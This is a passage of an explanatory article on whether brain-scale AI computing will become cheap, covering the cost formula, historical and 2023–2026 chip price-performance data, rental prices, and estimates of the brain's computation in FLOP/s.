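# Falling computing costs and the feasibility of brain-scale artificial intelligence

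## The argument that brain-scale computing will become cheap

Since the 1980s, forecasters of artificial intelligence have claimed, in one form or another, that a computer with the processing power of a human brain will one day cost $1,000, and some years later a few cents. They observe that computing has been getting cheaper for about a century and that the brain does a finite amount of information processing. If the price of computing keeps falling, a brain's worth of it must at some point become affordable, and then cheaper still.

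The best-known versions of this argument come from the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, expected suitable machines in the 2020s. Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, expected brain-scale computing to cost $1,000 around 2023 and one cent around 2037. Moravec thought the largest supercomputers of 1998 were already within a factor of a hundred of the human mind, but he could not see why anyone would use a $20 million machine to imitate one person when "millions of inexpensive original-model humans are available". He thought machines with human-like performance would make economic sense only once they cost less than humans, and he suggested a threshold of about $1,000 for the "brain".

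### Measuring computation and its price

The usual unit of computation today is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of numbers stored as significant digits and an exponent, much as in scientific notation. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020), a long survey of the estimates, uses this definition. FLOP measures an amount of work, while FLOP/s measures speed, as the number of operations a machine performs each second. *AI Sovereignty* (2026), a model of competition between states over AI, treats FLOP as a stock and FLOP/s as a flow. A machine that runs at 10^15 FLOP/s for a day (86,400 seconds) performs 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP.

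Moravec measured computing power in millions of instructions per second (MIPS) and Kurzweil in "calculations per second", neither of which is exactly equivalent to FLOP/s. But the argument uses order-of-magnitude (factor-of-ten) estimates, and Katja Grace (2015), who studies AI forecasts, judged that a rough equivalence between instructions and FLOP was "plenty of precision" for this purpose.

Precision is the number of bits a computer uses to store each number. The same chip performs more operations per second on shorter numbers, and the data behind Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) cover formats from 64-bit floating-point numbers down to 8-bit integers. To compare chips fairly, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, multiplies each chip's operations per second by the bits per number. On that measure, the average dollar spent on AI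 chips at the end of 2025 bought about 1.4 × 10^12 bit-operations per second, or roughly 9 × 10^10 operations per second on 16-bit numbers and twice as many on 8-bit ones. A price for brain-scale computing without a stated precision is therefore uncertain by a factor of two or more.

Price-performance is computing speed per dollar, adjusted for inflation. Kurzweil preferred it to Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every year or two, because it also reflects improvements in chip design. The doubling time is how long price-performance takes to double at a steady rate of growth, and in that time the price of a fixed amount of computing speed halves.

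### The cost formula

These quantities fit into one line:

cost(t) = B × p × 2^(−t/T)

B is brain-equivalent computation, the FLOP/s sufficient to do what a human brain does, given suitable software. Today's price of one FLOP/s is p, the number of years from now is t, and the doubling time in years is T.

As an invented example, let B be 10^16 FLOP/s, let one dollar buy 10^11 FLOP/s, and let T be two years. The hardware then costs $100,000 today. A hundredfold fall in price to $1,000 takes 6.6 doublings, or about 13 years, and a ten-million-fold fall to one cent takes 23 doublings, or about 46 years.

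Now suppose that B was too low by a factor of ten. The hardware would then cost $1 million today and reach $1,000 after about 20 years. The error delays the date by 3.3 doubling times, whatever the starting price, because 2^3.3 is about 10. In a footnote to *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) likewise wrote that a brain estimate ten times higher would add only three to five years, given doubling times of 12 to 18 months. Kurzweil went further and wrote that errors of "orders of magnitude" shift the prediction by a relatively small number of years.

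This tolerance is the main attraction of the argument. Most forecasts are worthless if their central input is wrong by a factor of ten, but this one survives such an error as long as T is short. *Human-level hardware timeline* (2017), from AI Impacts, the research group for which Grace was writing, solves the same relation for the waiting time and allows price-performance to grow by 16% to 78% a year, which corresponds to doubling times of 4.7 to 1.2 years. A tenfold error in B shifts the date by four years at the fast rate and by more than fifteen at the slow one. An error in T changes the whole wait proportionally. In the invented example, a doubling time of three years instead of two puts the $1,000 brain 20 years away instead of 13.

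The formula also assumes that programs run at the full speed given on the specification sheet. Real programs reach only a fraction of that speed, called utilisation. Answering the economist Robin Hanson (1998) in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, Moravec recalled trying in 1992 to fit a robot-mapping program onto a parallel computer with 4,096 processors. Delays in passing data between the processors limited the program to about 40 MIPS, when his desktop workstation already ran at 20. At 40% utilisation, a buyer needs two and a half times as many chips, and the predicted date is 1.3 doubling times later.

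### Buying the machine and paying by the hour

The costs so far are purchase prices, but employers pay people by the hour. Converting a machine's price to an hourly cost depends on how long it lasts and how many hours a week it runs. Grace assumed that a $1,000 brain would run 40 hours a week for a few years and got 16 cents an hour. (Three years at that rate is 6,240 hours.) If the same machine ran day and night for three years, it would run for about 26,300 hours and cost less than four cents an hour. So a brain for "$1,000" and a brain for "a few cents" an hour can be the same machine. Kurzweil's one-cent brain is computing capacity that a buyer could own outright for a cent, which is a hundred thousand times cheaper than the $1,000 machine and would take almost 17 more doublings in computing per dollar.

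Grace could not make sense of Moravec's threshold for this reason. She argued that a computer that replaces a $50-an-hour worker for three years should be worth around $1 million, so someone would build one long before the price fell to $1,000. AI Impacts similarly converted $100 an hour into $2.6 million up front. Both calculations assume that the machine works most hours of the day and night. At 40 hours a week, $50 an hour comes to $312,000 over three years. Even so, the gap between $1,000 and $1 million is ten doublings, the same as a thousandfold error in B.

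Moravec had worked through a version of this in the exchange with Hanson. In his toy model, the price of computing halves every year. A workstation that costs $100,000 a year to own and support reaches human performance in year 20, and a supercomputer that costs $10 million a year reaches it in year 14. He added that the supercomputer's users might have to wait several more years for cheap results, since few applications would be worth $10 million a year.

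The hourly figures above also leave out electricity and the rest of the server. Epoch AI's prices cover only the processor card or module. For Google and Amazon, which design chips largely for their own use, those prices are close to what the companies pay their manufacturing partners. A customer who rents by the hour also pays the owner's margin.

### Three meanings of brain-scale AI

The value of B depends on what the machine is supposed to have in common with a brain, and writers use "brain-scale" and "human-equivalent" to mean at least three different things.

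One standard for brain-scale computing is equal raw computation. AI Impacts calls hardware "human-level" when it performs as many computations per second as a brain at no greater cost. A machine could meet that standard even if it were only used to forecast the weather. The brain's computations are difficult to count. Carlsmith compares the problem to asking how many bricks are equivalent to a steel bridge. Bricks can make a bridge, but the question has no answer until the person asking says more about what they want to know.

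Another concept is equal task performance. A machine meets this standard if, for any cognitive task a human brain can do, it can turn the same inputs into equally good outputs. One of Carlsmith's examples is to read a paper submitted to *Nature* and, within a week, write a review as good as an average referee's. It doesn't matter how the machine does this or whether it is conscious. Carlsmith tries to estimate an amount of computation that is enough, which may be far more than the minimum. Similarly, counting the bricks in an existing bridge may show that 100,000 are enough to build it, but a better engineer might need fewer. Carlsmith found it not entirely clear which concept Moravec and Kurzweil had in mind, though there is some support for the view that they meant this one.

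The most demanding meaning is a copy of a brain. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, describe scanning a particular brain in detail and building a software model that behaves in essentially the same way. They call the model an emulation if it reproduces the brain's internal causal workings, and a simulation if it matches only the outward results. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, illustrate the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. It can imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it will most likely make up a plausible answer. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it was missing.

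Sandberg and Bostrom also distinguish an emulation with the full range of ordinary human behaviour and learning from one that keeps most of a single person's memories and skills. The computation required rises steeply with the biological detail in the model, so B may be much larger for a copy of a brain than for a system that only matches its task performance. However, a copy requires less insight. Its builders would need a database of the brain's parts and the rules by which those parts change from moment to moment, but not a theory of how intelligence arises from them, so much of the difficulty would shift from designing software to scanning the brain.

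### What the argument takes for granted

To get from the formula to cheap human-level AI, one has to accept five premises:

1. The price of computation keeps falling at something like its past rate.
2. Current estimates of B are close enough to give a useful date.
3. Memory, communication and energy do not come to dominate the cost.
4. Someone can produce the software at a bearable cost.
5. Brain-scale computation with that software gives human-level ability.

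The early advocates were more cautious about extrapolating the price trend than their reputation suggests. Bostrom doubted that Moore's law had much predictive power beyond about fifteen years, and said that longer-range forecasts would have to be based directly on what is physically feasible. Kurzweil accepted that transistors would stop shrinking by 2019 at the latest, but expected another technology to take over, as he thought had happened at least four times before.

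Each factor of ten in B takes about 3.3 doublings to cover, so uncertainty about B matters little only if it spans few factors of ten. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough for the task, and put the chance that it needs more than 10^21 at under 10%. Those two figures differ by six factors of ten, which is about 20 doublings, or 40 years at a two-year doubling time.

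Moravec and Bostrom both concluded that memory would roughly keep pace with speed. Carlsmith assumed that computers would have enough memory, and warned that his figures therefore do not show which actual computers could match a person. Zanichelli and colleagues now name memory capacity and the bandwidth between processors as the main hardware bottlenecks in simulating mammalian brains, ahead of raw processing.

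The software premise also involves the cost of training, which the formula leaves out because it covers only the hardware for inference. USCC's *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026), a guide that the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission wrote for Congress, defines training as the process by which a machine learning model learns from data, and inference as the use of the finished model on new data. Carlsmith cites an image-recognition network, ResNet-152, that needs about 10^10 FLOP to classify one picture and needed about 10^19 to train, a billion times more. Moravec anticipated this split. He imagined factory computers, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as a robot's own, that would do the training once and copy the results into any number of machines. The cost of training is then large, but it is spread over many copies.

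Hanson doubted that computing power was the main obstacle to good software. Moravec had shown progress keeping pace with hardware in fields such as chess and speech recognition, but many AI researchers had avoided those fields because they thought computing power limited progress there. They had instead chosen problems that they thought required more knowledge, which a faster machine might not help solve. Moravec answered that computer power was "the pacing factor for AI" under the circumstances of the time, but conceded that other bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers suddenly received enormous machines. Kurzweil called brain-scale hardware "necessary but not sufficient".

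Brain-scale hardware may not even be necessary for human-level AI. AI Impacts points out that very good software could make up for hardware below the brain's level, and very powerful hardware could make up for clumsy software, so human-level AI could arrive before or after the date that the formula gives. Grace described two extremes: the brain may use easy algorithmic ideas that the first group with enough hardware will soon find, or it may rely on algorithmic secrets that no realistic amount of hardware can replace. She thought most of the possibilities lay in between, and that they could be narrowed if the world passes brain-scale hardware and nothing much happens, since this would show that hardware was not overwhelmingly important.

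## How fast the price of computation falls

The first premise of the argument is that computation will keep getting cheaper at roughly its past rate. Most estimates put the doubling time of price-performance between one and a half and three years. A hundredfold fall in price would take about 10 years at the fastest of these rates and 20 at the slowest.

### The record from 1940 to 2021

AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015) compares several attempts to measure the long-term trend. In 2001, the economist William Nordhaus converted the speeds of machines from the previous century and a half into "standard operations", a weighted mixture of additions and multiplications. He found that performance per dollar had grown by an average of 55% a year since 1940, doubling every 1.6 years. Growth was below 30% a year in the 1960s and 1970s and around 80% a year from 1980 until his study.

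Using a different collection of processor prices, Sandberg and Bostrom found that MIPS per dollar grew tenfold every 5.6 years (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 5.9), or doubled every 1.7 years. When they measured FLOP/s on a standard test that solves systems of linear equations, a tenfold gain took 7.7 years. In 2014, Muehlhauser and Rieber found that MIPS per dollar had grown by 14.2 orders of magnitude over 74 years, or about one every five years.

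The agreement between these figures is weaker evidence than it looks, because Nordhaus relied heavily on data that Moravec had collected, as did Muehlhauser and Rieber. Data from before 1940 are also sparse. For that period, Muehlhauser and Rieber's data suggest a tenfold improvement every 20 years, while Nordhaus found that computing became slightly worse value for money. The price has fallen steadily only since the arrival of the electronic computer.

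The price of computation has not always fallen at a steady rate. AI Impacts found that, for the cheapest hardware on sale between about 2011 and 2017, the price fell tenfold every 10 to 16 years, which means the computation a dollar buys doubled every 3.0 to 4.8 years. At that rate, a hundredfold fall would take 20 to 32 years.

By then AI developers had largely moved to graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that carry out many calculations at once. In 2022 Epoch AI merged two datasets into a list of 470 GPU models released between 2006 and 2021, and compared their peak speeds on 32-bit numbers with their prices. FLOP/s per dollar doubled every 2.46 years, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.24 to 2.72. The doubling time was 2.07 years for the 26 models that researchers had used in well-known machine-learning work, and 2.95 years for the best-value GPU in each month.

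Epoch settled on a doubling time of about 2.5 years and gave little weight to the faster figure for machine-learning chips. With only 26 GPU models, the difference from the full set was not statistically significant, and laboratories may simply have started buying better GPUs over time. Epoch's estimate is much slower than "Huang's law", a claim by Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang that GPUs improve 25-fold every five years, which would be a doubling every 1.1 years. It is faster than most earlier GPU estimates. Bergal's 2019 analysis, for example, gave 4.4 years at 32 bits and 1.8 years for one kind of 16-bit operation. Bergal had followed only the best-value chips, and Epoch thought nine data points were too few to support the 1.8-year figure.

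### AI chips from 2023 to 2025

The 2022 study counted a rarely sold GPU as heavily as a bestseller. Epoch AI's 2026 analysis corrects for this with sales figures for 24 AI chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon, Huawei and Cambricon. For each quarter from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, Epoch added up the peak performance of all units sold and divided the total by what buyers spent on them, in constant 2025 dollars. Each chip therefore counts in proportion to the amount buyers spent on it.

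Performance is again measured in bit-operations per second (operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number), so a chip scores 1.6 × 10^16 whether it performs 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers or 2 × 10^15 on 8-bit numbers.

On this measure, the average dollar bought 5.6 × 10^11 bit-operations per second in the first quarter of 2023 and 1.4 × 10^12 in the last quarter of 2025. An exponential curve fitted to the twelve quarters rises by 49% a year (90% confidence interval: 36% to 66%), which means it doubles every 1.7 years (1.4 to 2.3).

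Very little of that growth happened in the first half of the period. Price-performance rose 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Two Blackwell products, the GB200 and the GB300, took 20% of spending in the last quarter of 2024 and 79% a year later. A GB300 offers about 2.3 times as much performance per dollar as an H100, the main chip of the previous generation, bought at its 2025 price. The H100's own price fell only from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025.

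So the 49% mostly measures one change of generation, and the fitted rate depends on where that change falls within the period. From the first quarter to the last, performance per dollar rose by a factor of 2.5 in two and three-quarter years, or 40% a year, doubling every 2.1 years. Once most buyers had switched, the rise almost stopped. Epoch's quarterly figures imply a gain of only 2 or 3% between the third and fourth quarters of 2025. The confidence interval accounts only for the scatter of the twelve quarters around the fitted line, and not for the possibility that the next generation will come later or improve less.

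A longer comparison gives some support to the same rate. In 2025 dollars, a GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as Nvidia's P100 did at its launch in 2016 and delivers roughly 200 times the performance, or about 37 times the performance per dollar. That is 5.2 doublings in nine years, or one every 1.7 years.

| Series | Period | Unit | Doubling time (years) | Tenfold gain (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
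| Nordhaus | 1940–2001 | Standard operations | 1.6 | 5.3 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | To 2008 | MIPS | 1.7 | 5.6 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | To 2008 | FLOP/s | 2.3 | 7.7 |
| Muehlhauser and Rieber | 1940–2014 | MIPS | 1.6 | 5.2 |
| Cheapest hardware | About 2011–2017 | FLOP/s, 32-bit | 3.0–4.8 | 10–16 |
| 470 GPU models | 2006–2021 | FLOP/s, 32-bit | 2.5 | 8.2 |
| 24 AI chips, weighted by sales | 2023–2025 | Bit-operations per second | 1.7 | 5.8 |

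Reasonable values for T in the cost formula are 1.7 and 2.5 years. The first matches recent AI chips, and the second matches a much larger set of GPUs over a longer period. The price falls a hundredfold in 11 years with the first value and in almost 17 with the second.

### What 10^15 FLOP/s costs

The formula also needs a current price. Dividing 1.4 × 10^12 bit-operations per second per dollar by 16 gives 8.75 × 10^10 16-bit operations per second per dollar. A machine with 10^15 FLOP/s at that precision therefore costs 10^15 ÷ (8.75 × 10^10), or about $11,400. The table applies the same conversion to other chips in Epoch's data.

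| Purchase | Bit-operations per second per dollar | Price of 10^15 operations per second, 16-bit | The same, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average, first quarter of 2023 | 5.6 × 10^11 | $28,600 | $14,300 |
| Nvidia H100 at its 2025 price | 6.1 × 10^11 | $26,000 | $13,000 |
| Average, last quarter of 2025 | 1.4 × 10^12 | $11,400 | $5,700 |
| Google TPU v6e | 3.6 × 10^12 | $4,400 | $2,200 |

Google's chip is so cheap partly because the price is Google's own cost, which an outside buyer could not expect to match.

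These prices cover only the chip and assume it runs at its theoretical peak. If a program reaches 40% utilisation, 10^15 useful FLOP/s cost about $28,600 at the end-of-2025 average. The conversion also assumes that a chip runs half as fast each time the numbers double in length, which is only a rough rule. A chip that gets its best score from 4-bit numbers may be slower at 16 bits than the table implies, which would make its 16-bit price correspondingly higher.

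### Why computation gets cheaper

Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) attributes the recent gains to denser transistors, better chip designs and lower precision. Chip prices have risen. Nvidia's flagship cost $5,700 in 2016 and $34,000 in 2022, but the later chip performs 17 times as much computation per dollar, so it must perform roughly a hundred times as much in total.

Denser transistors let a designer fit more arithmetic circuits on the same area of silicon. Moore's law concerns this density, which improves price-performance only as long as a denser chip does not cost proportionally more to make.

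Chip design matters because a general-purpose processor devotes much of its circuitry to flexibility that AI programs do not need. Most of the work in a neural network is matrix multiplication, and AI chips have dedicated circuits for it. For example, Nvidia's RTX 4090, a $1,600 graphics card, reaches about 82 × 10^12 FLOP/s on its general-purpose circuits and 330 × 10^12 on its matrix circuits with 16-bit numbers, according to a commenter on *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance*, a 2023 forecasting post.

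Lower precision is the third source of gains. AI developers now use 8-bit or even 4-bit numbers where they once used 32-bit ones. Each halving of the number of bits roughly doubles a chip's speed, so chips run about four times faster at 8 bits than at 32, and about eight times faster at 4 bits. Epoch AI thinks there is little or no room to reduce precision further.

The end of gains from shorter numbers will affect some price series more than others. In the series measured in bit-operations, a chip that doubles its speed by halving its precision scores no higher, and the 470-GPU study held precision at 32 bits throughout. Neither trend depended mainly on shorter numbers, so neither should stop because numbers cannot get any shorter. But forecasts that count operations of any length include two or three extra doublings that will not recur.

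### Why the measures disagree

Even for a single chip, price-performance depends on which of its listed peak speeds is used. The RTX 4090 reaches 661 × 10^12 operations per second with 8-bit numbers, and 1,321 × 10^12 if half of the numbers in the calculation are zeros that the chip can skip. Depending on the listed speed chosen, 10^15 operations per second cost from $1,200 to $19,400 on this card. In the same discussion, the author and the commenter disagreed about whether Google's or Nvidia's chips were better value, in part because they were comparing different kinds of peak speed.

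With 8-bit numbers and without skipping zeros, the same card costs about $2,400 per 10^15 operations per second, less than half of what the average buyer of AI chips paid at the end of 2025. Companies that spend billions on data-centre chips are evidently paying for more than peak arithmetic speed. Epoch AI notes that performance on real work also depends on software support, memory bandwidth and the links between chips.

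Adjusting for consumer price inflation makes a smaller difference. Epoch's growth rate of 49% a year would be 45% without the adjustment. There is no price index for AI goods and services, so Our World in Data chose the US consumer price index, which shows what else the same money could have bought.

The seller's margin matters much more. Epoch AI estimates that the chips four designers sold in 2025 contained about $53 billion worth of components, including memory, packaging and assembly. Buyers spent about $196 billion that year on the 24 chips in the price-performance series, which covers two more designers. The two totals don't cover exactly the same chips, but they suggest that the price was three to four times the cost of the parts. The difference also has to cover research and development and other expenses, so not all of it is profit. A commenter on the 2023 post, who had worked as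 a chip designer, made the same point with company accounts. In the financial year that ended in January 2024, Nvidia took in $61 billion, spent $17 billion on production and $9 billion on research, and had an operating income of $33 billion. AMD took in $23 billion, spent $12 billion on production and $6 billion on research, and had an operating income of $0.4 billion.

The chips also need servers, networks, cooling and a building. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Huang put the cost of a gigawatt of AI infrastructure at about $50 billion. An AI chip draws around 1,000 watts at full load, so a gigawatt can power at most a million of them. The complete facility therefore costs at least $50,000 per chip, including the chip itself.

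### Rental and memory prices up to late 2026

Epoch's series ends with 2025 because its sales estimates for later quarters are incomplete. Rental prices are more up to date, and they rose for much of 2026, which counts against the argument that computation is getting cheaper. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, reported at the end of November that GPU rents had risen over the year while the prices AI companies charge users had plunged.

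Rental prices are hard to determine. In mid-October 2026, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compared two measures for the H100. An index of transactions at specialised cloud companies was $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price across 36 listings was $3.53.

An H100 performs about 10^15 FLOP/s at 16 bits, so $2.74 is also the hourly rent for that much peak computing. At this rate, a customer pays the chip's 2025 purchase price in about 13 months. Someone who bought 10^15 FLOP/s at the end-of-2025 average of $11,400 and ran it continuously for three years would pay 43 cents an hour for the chips. Rent also covers the server, the electricity, the building and the freedom to stop renting, but the gap between owning and renting is still large. The H100 came out in 2022 and better-value chips are now available, so its rent should have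 been falling steadily. A high rent for a four-year-old chip is a sign of scarcity.

Rental prices also depend on the length of the contract. Cape Fear Advisors calculated revenue per megawatt of data-centre capacity from company disclosures. Contracts of three to six months brought in about $40 million per megawatt a year, contracts of three years just over $20 million, and contracts of five years between $9.7 million and $18.7 million. The cost of building the facility, spread over five years, was $8.6 million to $11.4 million a year. A forecast based on short-term rents could therefore start from a price two to four times too high.

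The scarcity had begun to ease by the end of the year. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus in late November. Parekh (2026) reported in the newsletter *AI* that SpaceX, which rents out data-centre capacity, had cut its rate for Blackwell chips from $15.50 to about $11. He also expected new curbs on Chinese companies' remote use of Nvidia chips to free up capacity for American customers. In December, The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need* cited brokers who suspected that some startups had committed to more capacity than they could use.

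Memory was the tightest part of the supply chain at the end of 2025. High-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor, is the most expensive component of an AI chip, and nearly all of it comes from Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron. A Micron executive called the shortage "the most significant disconnect between demand and supply" in his 25 years in the industry. According to Epoch AI, demand for AI chips in 2025 raised memory prices for makers of phones, cars and games consoles, who buy from the same companies.

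Despite the memory shortage, the chips that buyers chose in 2025 offered 91% more performance per dollar than those they had bought in 2024. Epoch's method might have missed a modest effect of the shortage, because it holds the price of every chip in the series except the H100 fixed from launch and so would not show later increases.

Shortages have therefore interrupted the decline for people who rent, at least for most of 2026, but purchase prices per operation kept falling up to the end of 2025. Rents rose in 2026 even though supply was growing quickly. Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts the growth in newly sold computing capacity at about 2.5 times a year since 2024, so demand must have been growing faster still. A price increase driven by demand can reverse within weeks, as this one began to do in November.

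### The case that the decline will slow

The main reason to expect a slowdown is that transistors cannot shrink forever. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report on AI forecasting, quoted by Epoch AI, said that Moore's law had described growth reasonably well until the mid-2000s. She estimated that computing per dollar doubled every three to four years between about 2008 and 2018. The former chip designer also saw the size of the silicon atom as a real obstacle. He thought the industry might have to abandon the basic transistor type it has used for 50 years, which would slow progress for a while.

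He supported this with a list of the cheapest ways to buy a given amount of computing. The first hundredfold price drop on the list took six years, from 1997 to 2003. The next took nine years, and the one after that took eleven, ending in 2023. The doubling time for computing per dollar therefore rose from 0.9 years to 1.4 and then to 1.7. His figures come from Wikipedia, and AI Impacts had called an earlier version of its list "dubious" after failing to confirm the most recent price. Even if the figures are accurate, they show that progress has slowed to roughly the rate in Epoch's sales-weighted series.

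Stacking transistors in layers would get around the limit on their size, but another commenter objected that limits on energy and heat would force most of the transistors in such a chip to stay off most of the time.

Costs outside the chip may also rise. Phillips expected AI to become more expensive to provide because of higher borrowing costs and growing political resistance to data-centre construction. Cheaper chips would not remove either problem. If processors keep getting cheaper while buildings and finance do not, the price of a complete system will fall more slowly than the price of the chip.

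### The case that it will continue

So far, a new generation of hardware has always arrived, despite many predictions that computing would stop getting cheaper. Epoch AI judged in November 2026 that Blackwell chips continue the trend of performance per dollar doubling roughly every 2.5 years since the early 2010s. New designs kept coming in 2026. Between the second and third quarters, Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPU chips grew by about 65% in number and doubled in total computing power, so the average chip shipped became about a fifth more powerful.

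Prices could also fall without better technology. If competition pushed the price of AI chips down to the cost of their components, computing would become three to four times cheaper, equivalent to almost two doublings of computation per dollar. Buyers could get part of this saving by switching to chips like Google's. But the saving could happen only once, and a company that sold chips at the cost of their components would have no money left to design the next one.

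Operations per second may understate progress for some uses. Epoch AI has an index of how well hardware runs trained models, which accounts for memory and communication between chips. By that index, the world's capacity to run AI agents, models that carry out tasks in many steps, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity measured in 8-bit operations grew 2.6-fold. These figures measure total capacity, not price, but they suggest that newer chips' performance on this kind of work is improving faster than their arithmetic speed.

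The boldest claim is that the decline is speeding up. *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* starts from Kurzweil's chart of computing per dollar since 1900 and adds a recent graphics card, AMD's RX 7600, which offered 21.4 × 10^12 FLOP/s for $270. The paper's curve is a double exponential, so its doubling time keeps shrinking instead of staying constant as it would under ordinary exponential growth. By 2023 the doubling time was down to 0.93 years. Continued to 2030, the curve gives roughly a thousandfold gain in computing per dollar over 2023, compared with about tenfold for an ordinary exponential.

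The proposed explanation is that each type of hardware follows an S-curve, improving slowly at first, then quickly, then leveling off, by which time another type is ready to take over. Estimates like Epoch's cover only a decade or two, so on this view they capture the GPU's leveling off but miss whatever comes next. The author added that price depends on economics as well as engineering, and that mass production could make chips much cheaper even if they got no faster.

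The author had fitted the curve by eye, and commenters replied that there was no theoretical reason to choose it and that it ignored physical limits. The long record also does not show a doubling time that keeps shrinking. Growth slowed in the 1960s and 1970s, sped up after 1980, and was slower again for GPUs after 2006.

If performance per dollar had kept doubling every 0.93 years, it would have risen almost eightfold between the first quarter of 2023 and the last quarter of 2025. For the average AI chip purchase in Epoch's data, it rose by a factor of 2.5. The best value available, which is what the chart tracks, improved even less. The RX 7600 already offered about 2.5 × 10^12 bit-operations per second per dollar in 2023, and the cheapest chip in Epoch's data, Google's TPU v6e, offers 3.6 × 10^12. Mass production did little to help, since the H100's price fell by only 13% in two years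 while Nvidia sold tens of billions of dollars' worth. The 0.93-year estimate came with the caveat that the trend might turn out to have ended in 2023 if no new type of hardware replaced the GPU.

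## How much computation matches a human brain

The cost formula also requires a value for B, brain-equivalent computation, which is far less certain than the price of chips. Most measurements of the doubling time agree to within a factor of two, but estimates of the brain's computation range from about 10^12 to 10^17 operations per second, even among writers who use the same basic method.

Carlsmith reviewed these estimates in his 2020 survey and consulted more than 30 experts. He concluded that, given suitable software, 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match a human brain, and the chance of needing more than 10^21 is below 10%. He thought such software might be very hard to produce. These probabilities are his own degrees of belief, and his training is in philosophy. He warned that the experts he spoke to may have leaned towards low figures.

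He considered four methods. The mechanistic method adds up the computation needed to model the brain's cells in enough detail to reproduce what the brain can do. The functional method takes the computation machines use to imitate the work of one part of the brain and scales it up to the whole brain. The limit method derives a maximum from the brain's energy use, and the communication method starts from the rate at which neurons exchange signals. He put most weight on the mechanistic method and only sketched the communication method.

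### Counting signals between neurons

A neuron receives signals through branching extensions called dendrites. When the voltage across its membrane passes a threshold, the neuron fires an electrical pulse, or spike, along a fibre called the axon. The spike travels to junctions with other neurons, called synapses, where it can release chemicals that raise or lower the next neuron's voltage. The size of this effect is called the synapse's weight.

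Carlsmith assumed that a process inside a cell matters to task performance only if it changes the signals that the cell sends to other cells. A model that gets those signals right can leave out most of the cell's chemistry.

The human brain has about 10^11 neurons and between 10^14 and 10^15 synapses. If each neuron fires 0.1 to 1 times a second, between 10^13 and 10^15 spikes reach synapses every second. The simplest model spends one FLOP on each spike, to add the synapse's weight to the receiving neuron's voltage. The high-end figure is 100 FLOPs. That covers a 2010 estimate by Sarpeshkar, who allowed 40 FLOPs for the way a synapse's effect changes over about 20 milliseconds, and leaves a margin for other complications. Multiplied out, the two ends are:

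10^14 synapses × 0.1 spikes per second × 1 FLOP = 10^13 FLOP/s

10^15 synapses × 1 spike per second × 100 FLOPs = 10^17 FLOP/s

The gap between them is 13.3 doublings of price-performance, or 23 to 33 years at doubling times of 1.7 to 2.5 years.

Older estimates were often higher because they assumed faster firing. Bostrom's 1998 estimate of 10^17 operations per second assumed an average of about 100 spikes a second. At one spike a second, the same calculation gives 10^15. The lower rate is easier to reconcile with the brain's energy supply. Lennie calculated in 2003 that if neurons in the cortex averaged 1.8 spikes a second, they would use more energy than the whole brain normally does. He estimated that they average 0.16 spikes a second. If the true average is instead about 10, the top of the range rises to 10^18 FLOP/s.

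The arithmetic probably doesn't need to be very precise. Most estimates of the information in a synapse's weight are five bits or fewer, and Carlsmith guessed that 8-bit numbers would be adequate. Using 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones roughly halves the price of the computation.

The range also assumes that a synapse needs no computation except when a spike arrives, which keeps the estimate low. Many brain simulations instead update every synapse at fixed intervals. With one-millisecond steps, that requires between 10^17 and 10^18 updates a second, and if each synapse receives one spike a second, 999 of every 1,000 updates process no spike. He regarded this waste as an engineering problem that new chips could avoid, but anyone using chips that cannot skip the empty updates would have to pay for the computing power to run them.

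Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Prof. Barak Pearlmutter* (2019) records one of the interviews behind the survey. Pearlmutter, a computer scientist at Maynooth University, considered 100 full-precision FLOPs per spike "pretty pessimistic", because a synapse probably stores very little information. But he thought 100 FLOPs per spike, doubled to allow for learning, was a fairly reasonable basis for an overall estimate. At 10^13 to 10^15 spikes per second, this gives 2 × 10^15 to 2 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

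### Deciding when to fire

A model also has to compute when each neuron fires. Pearlmutter expected this computation to be "in the noise", since there are far fewer neurons than synapses. Carlsmith was less sure. A model may need to process a synapse only once a second, when a spike arrives, but may have to check a thousand times a second whether a neuron should fire. These more frequent checks can offset the smaller number of neurons.

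The cost then depends on the model of the neuron. The table scales several models up to the whole brain.

| Model of one neuron | FLOPs per millisecond | FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of an artificial neural network, updated every 10 milliseconds | 0.1 | 10^13 |
| Izhikevich's spiking model | 13 | 10^15 |
| Hodgkin–Huxley model | 1,200 | 10^17 |
| Deep network that imitates a detailed cortical neuron | About 2 × 10^7 | 2 × 10^21 |
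| Detailed cortical neuron | Perhaps 10^10 | 10^24 |

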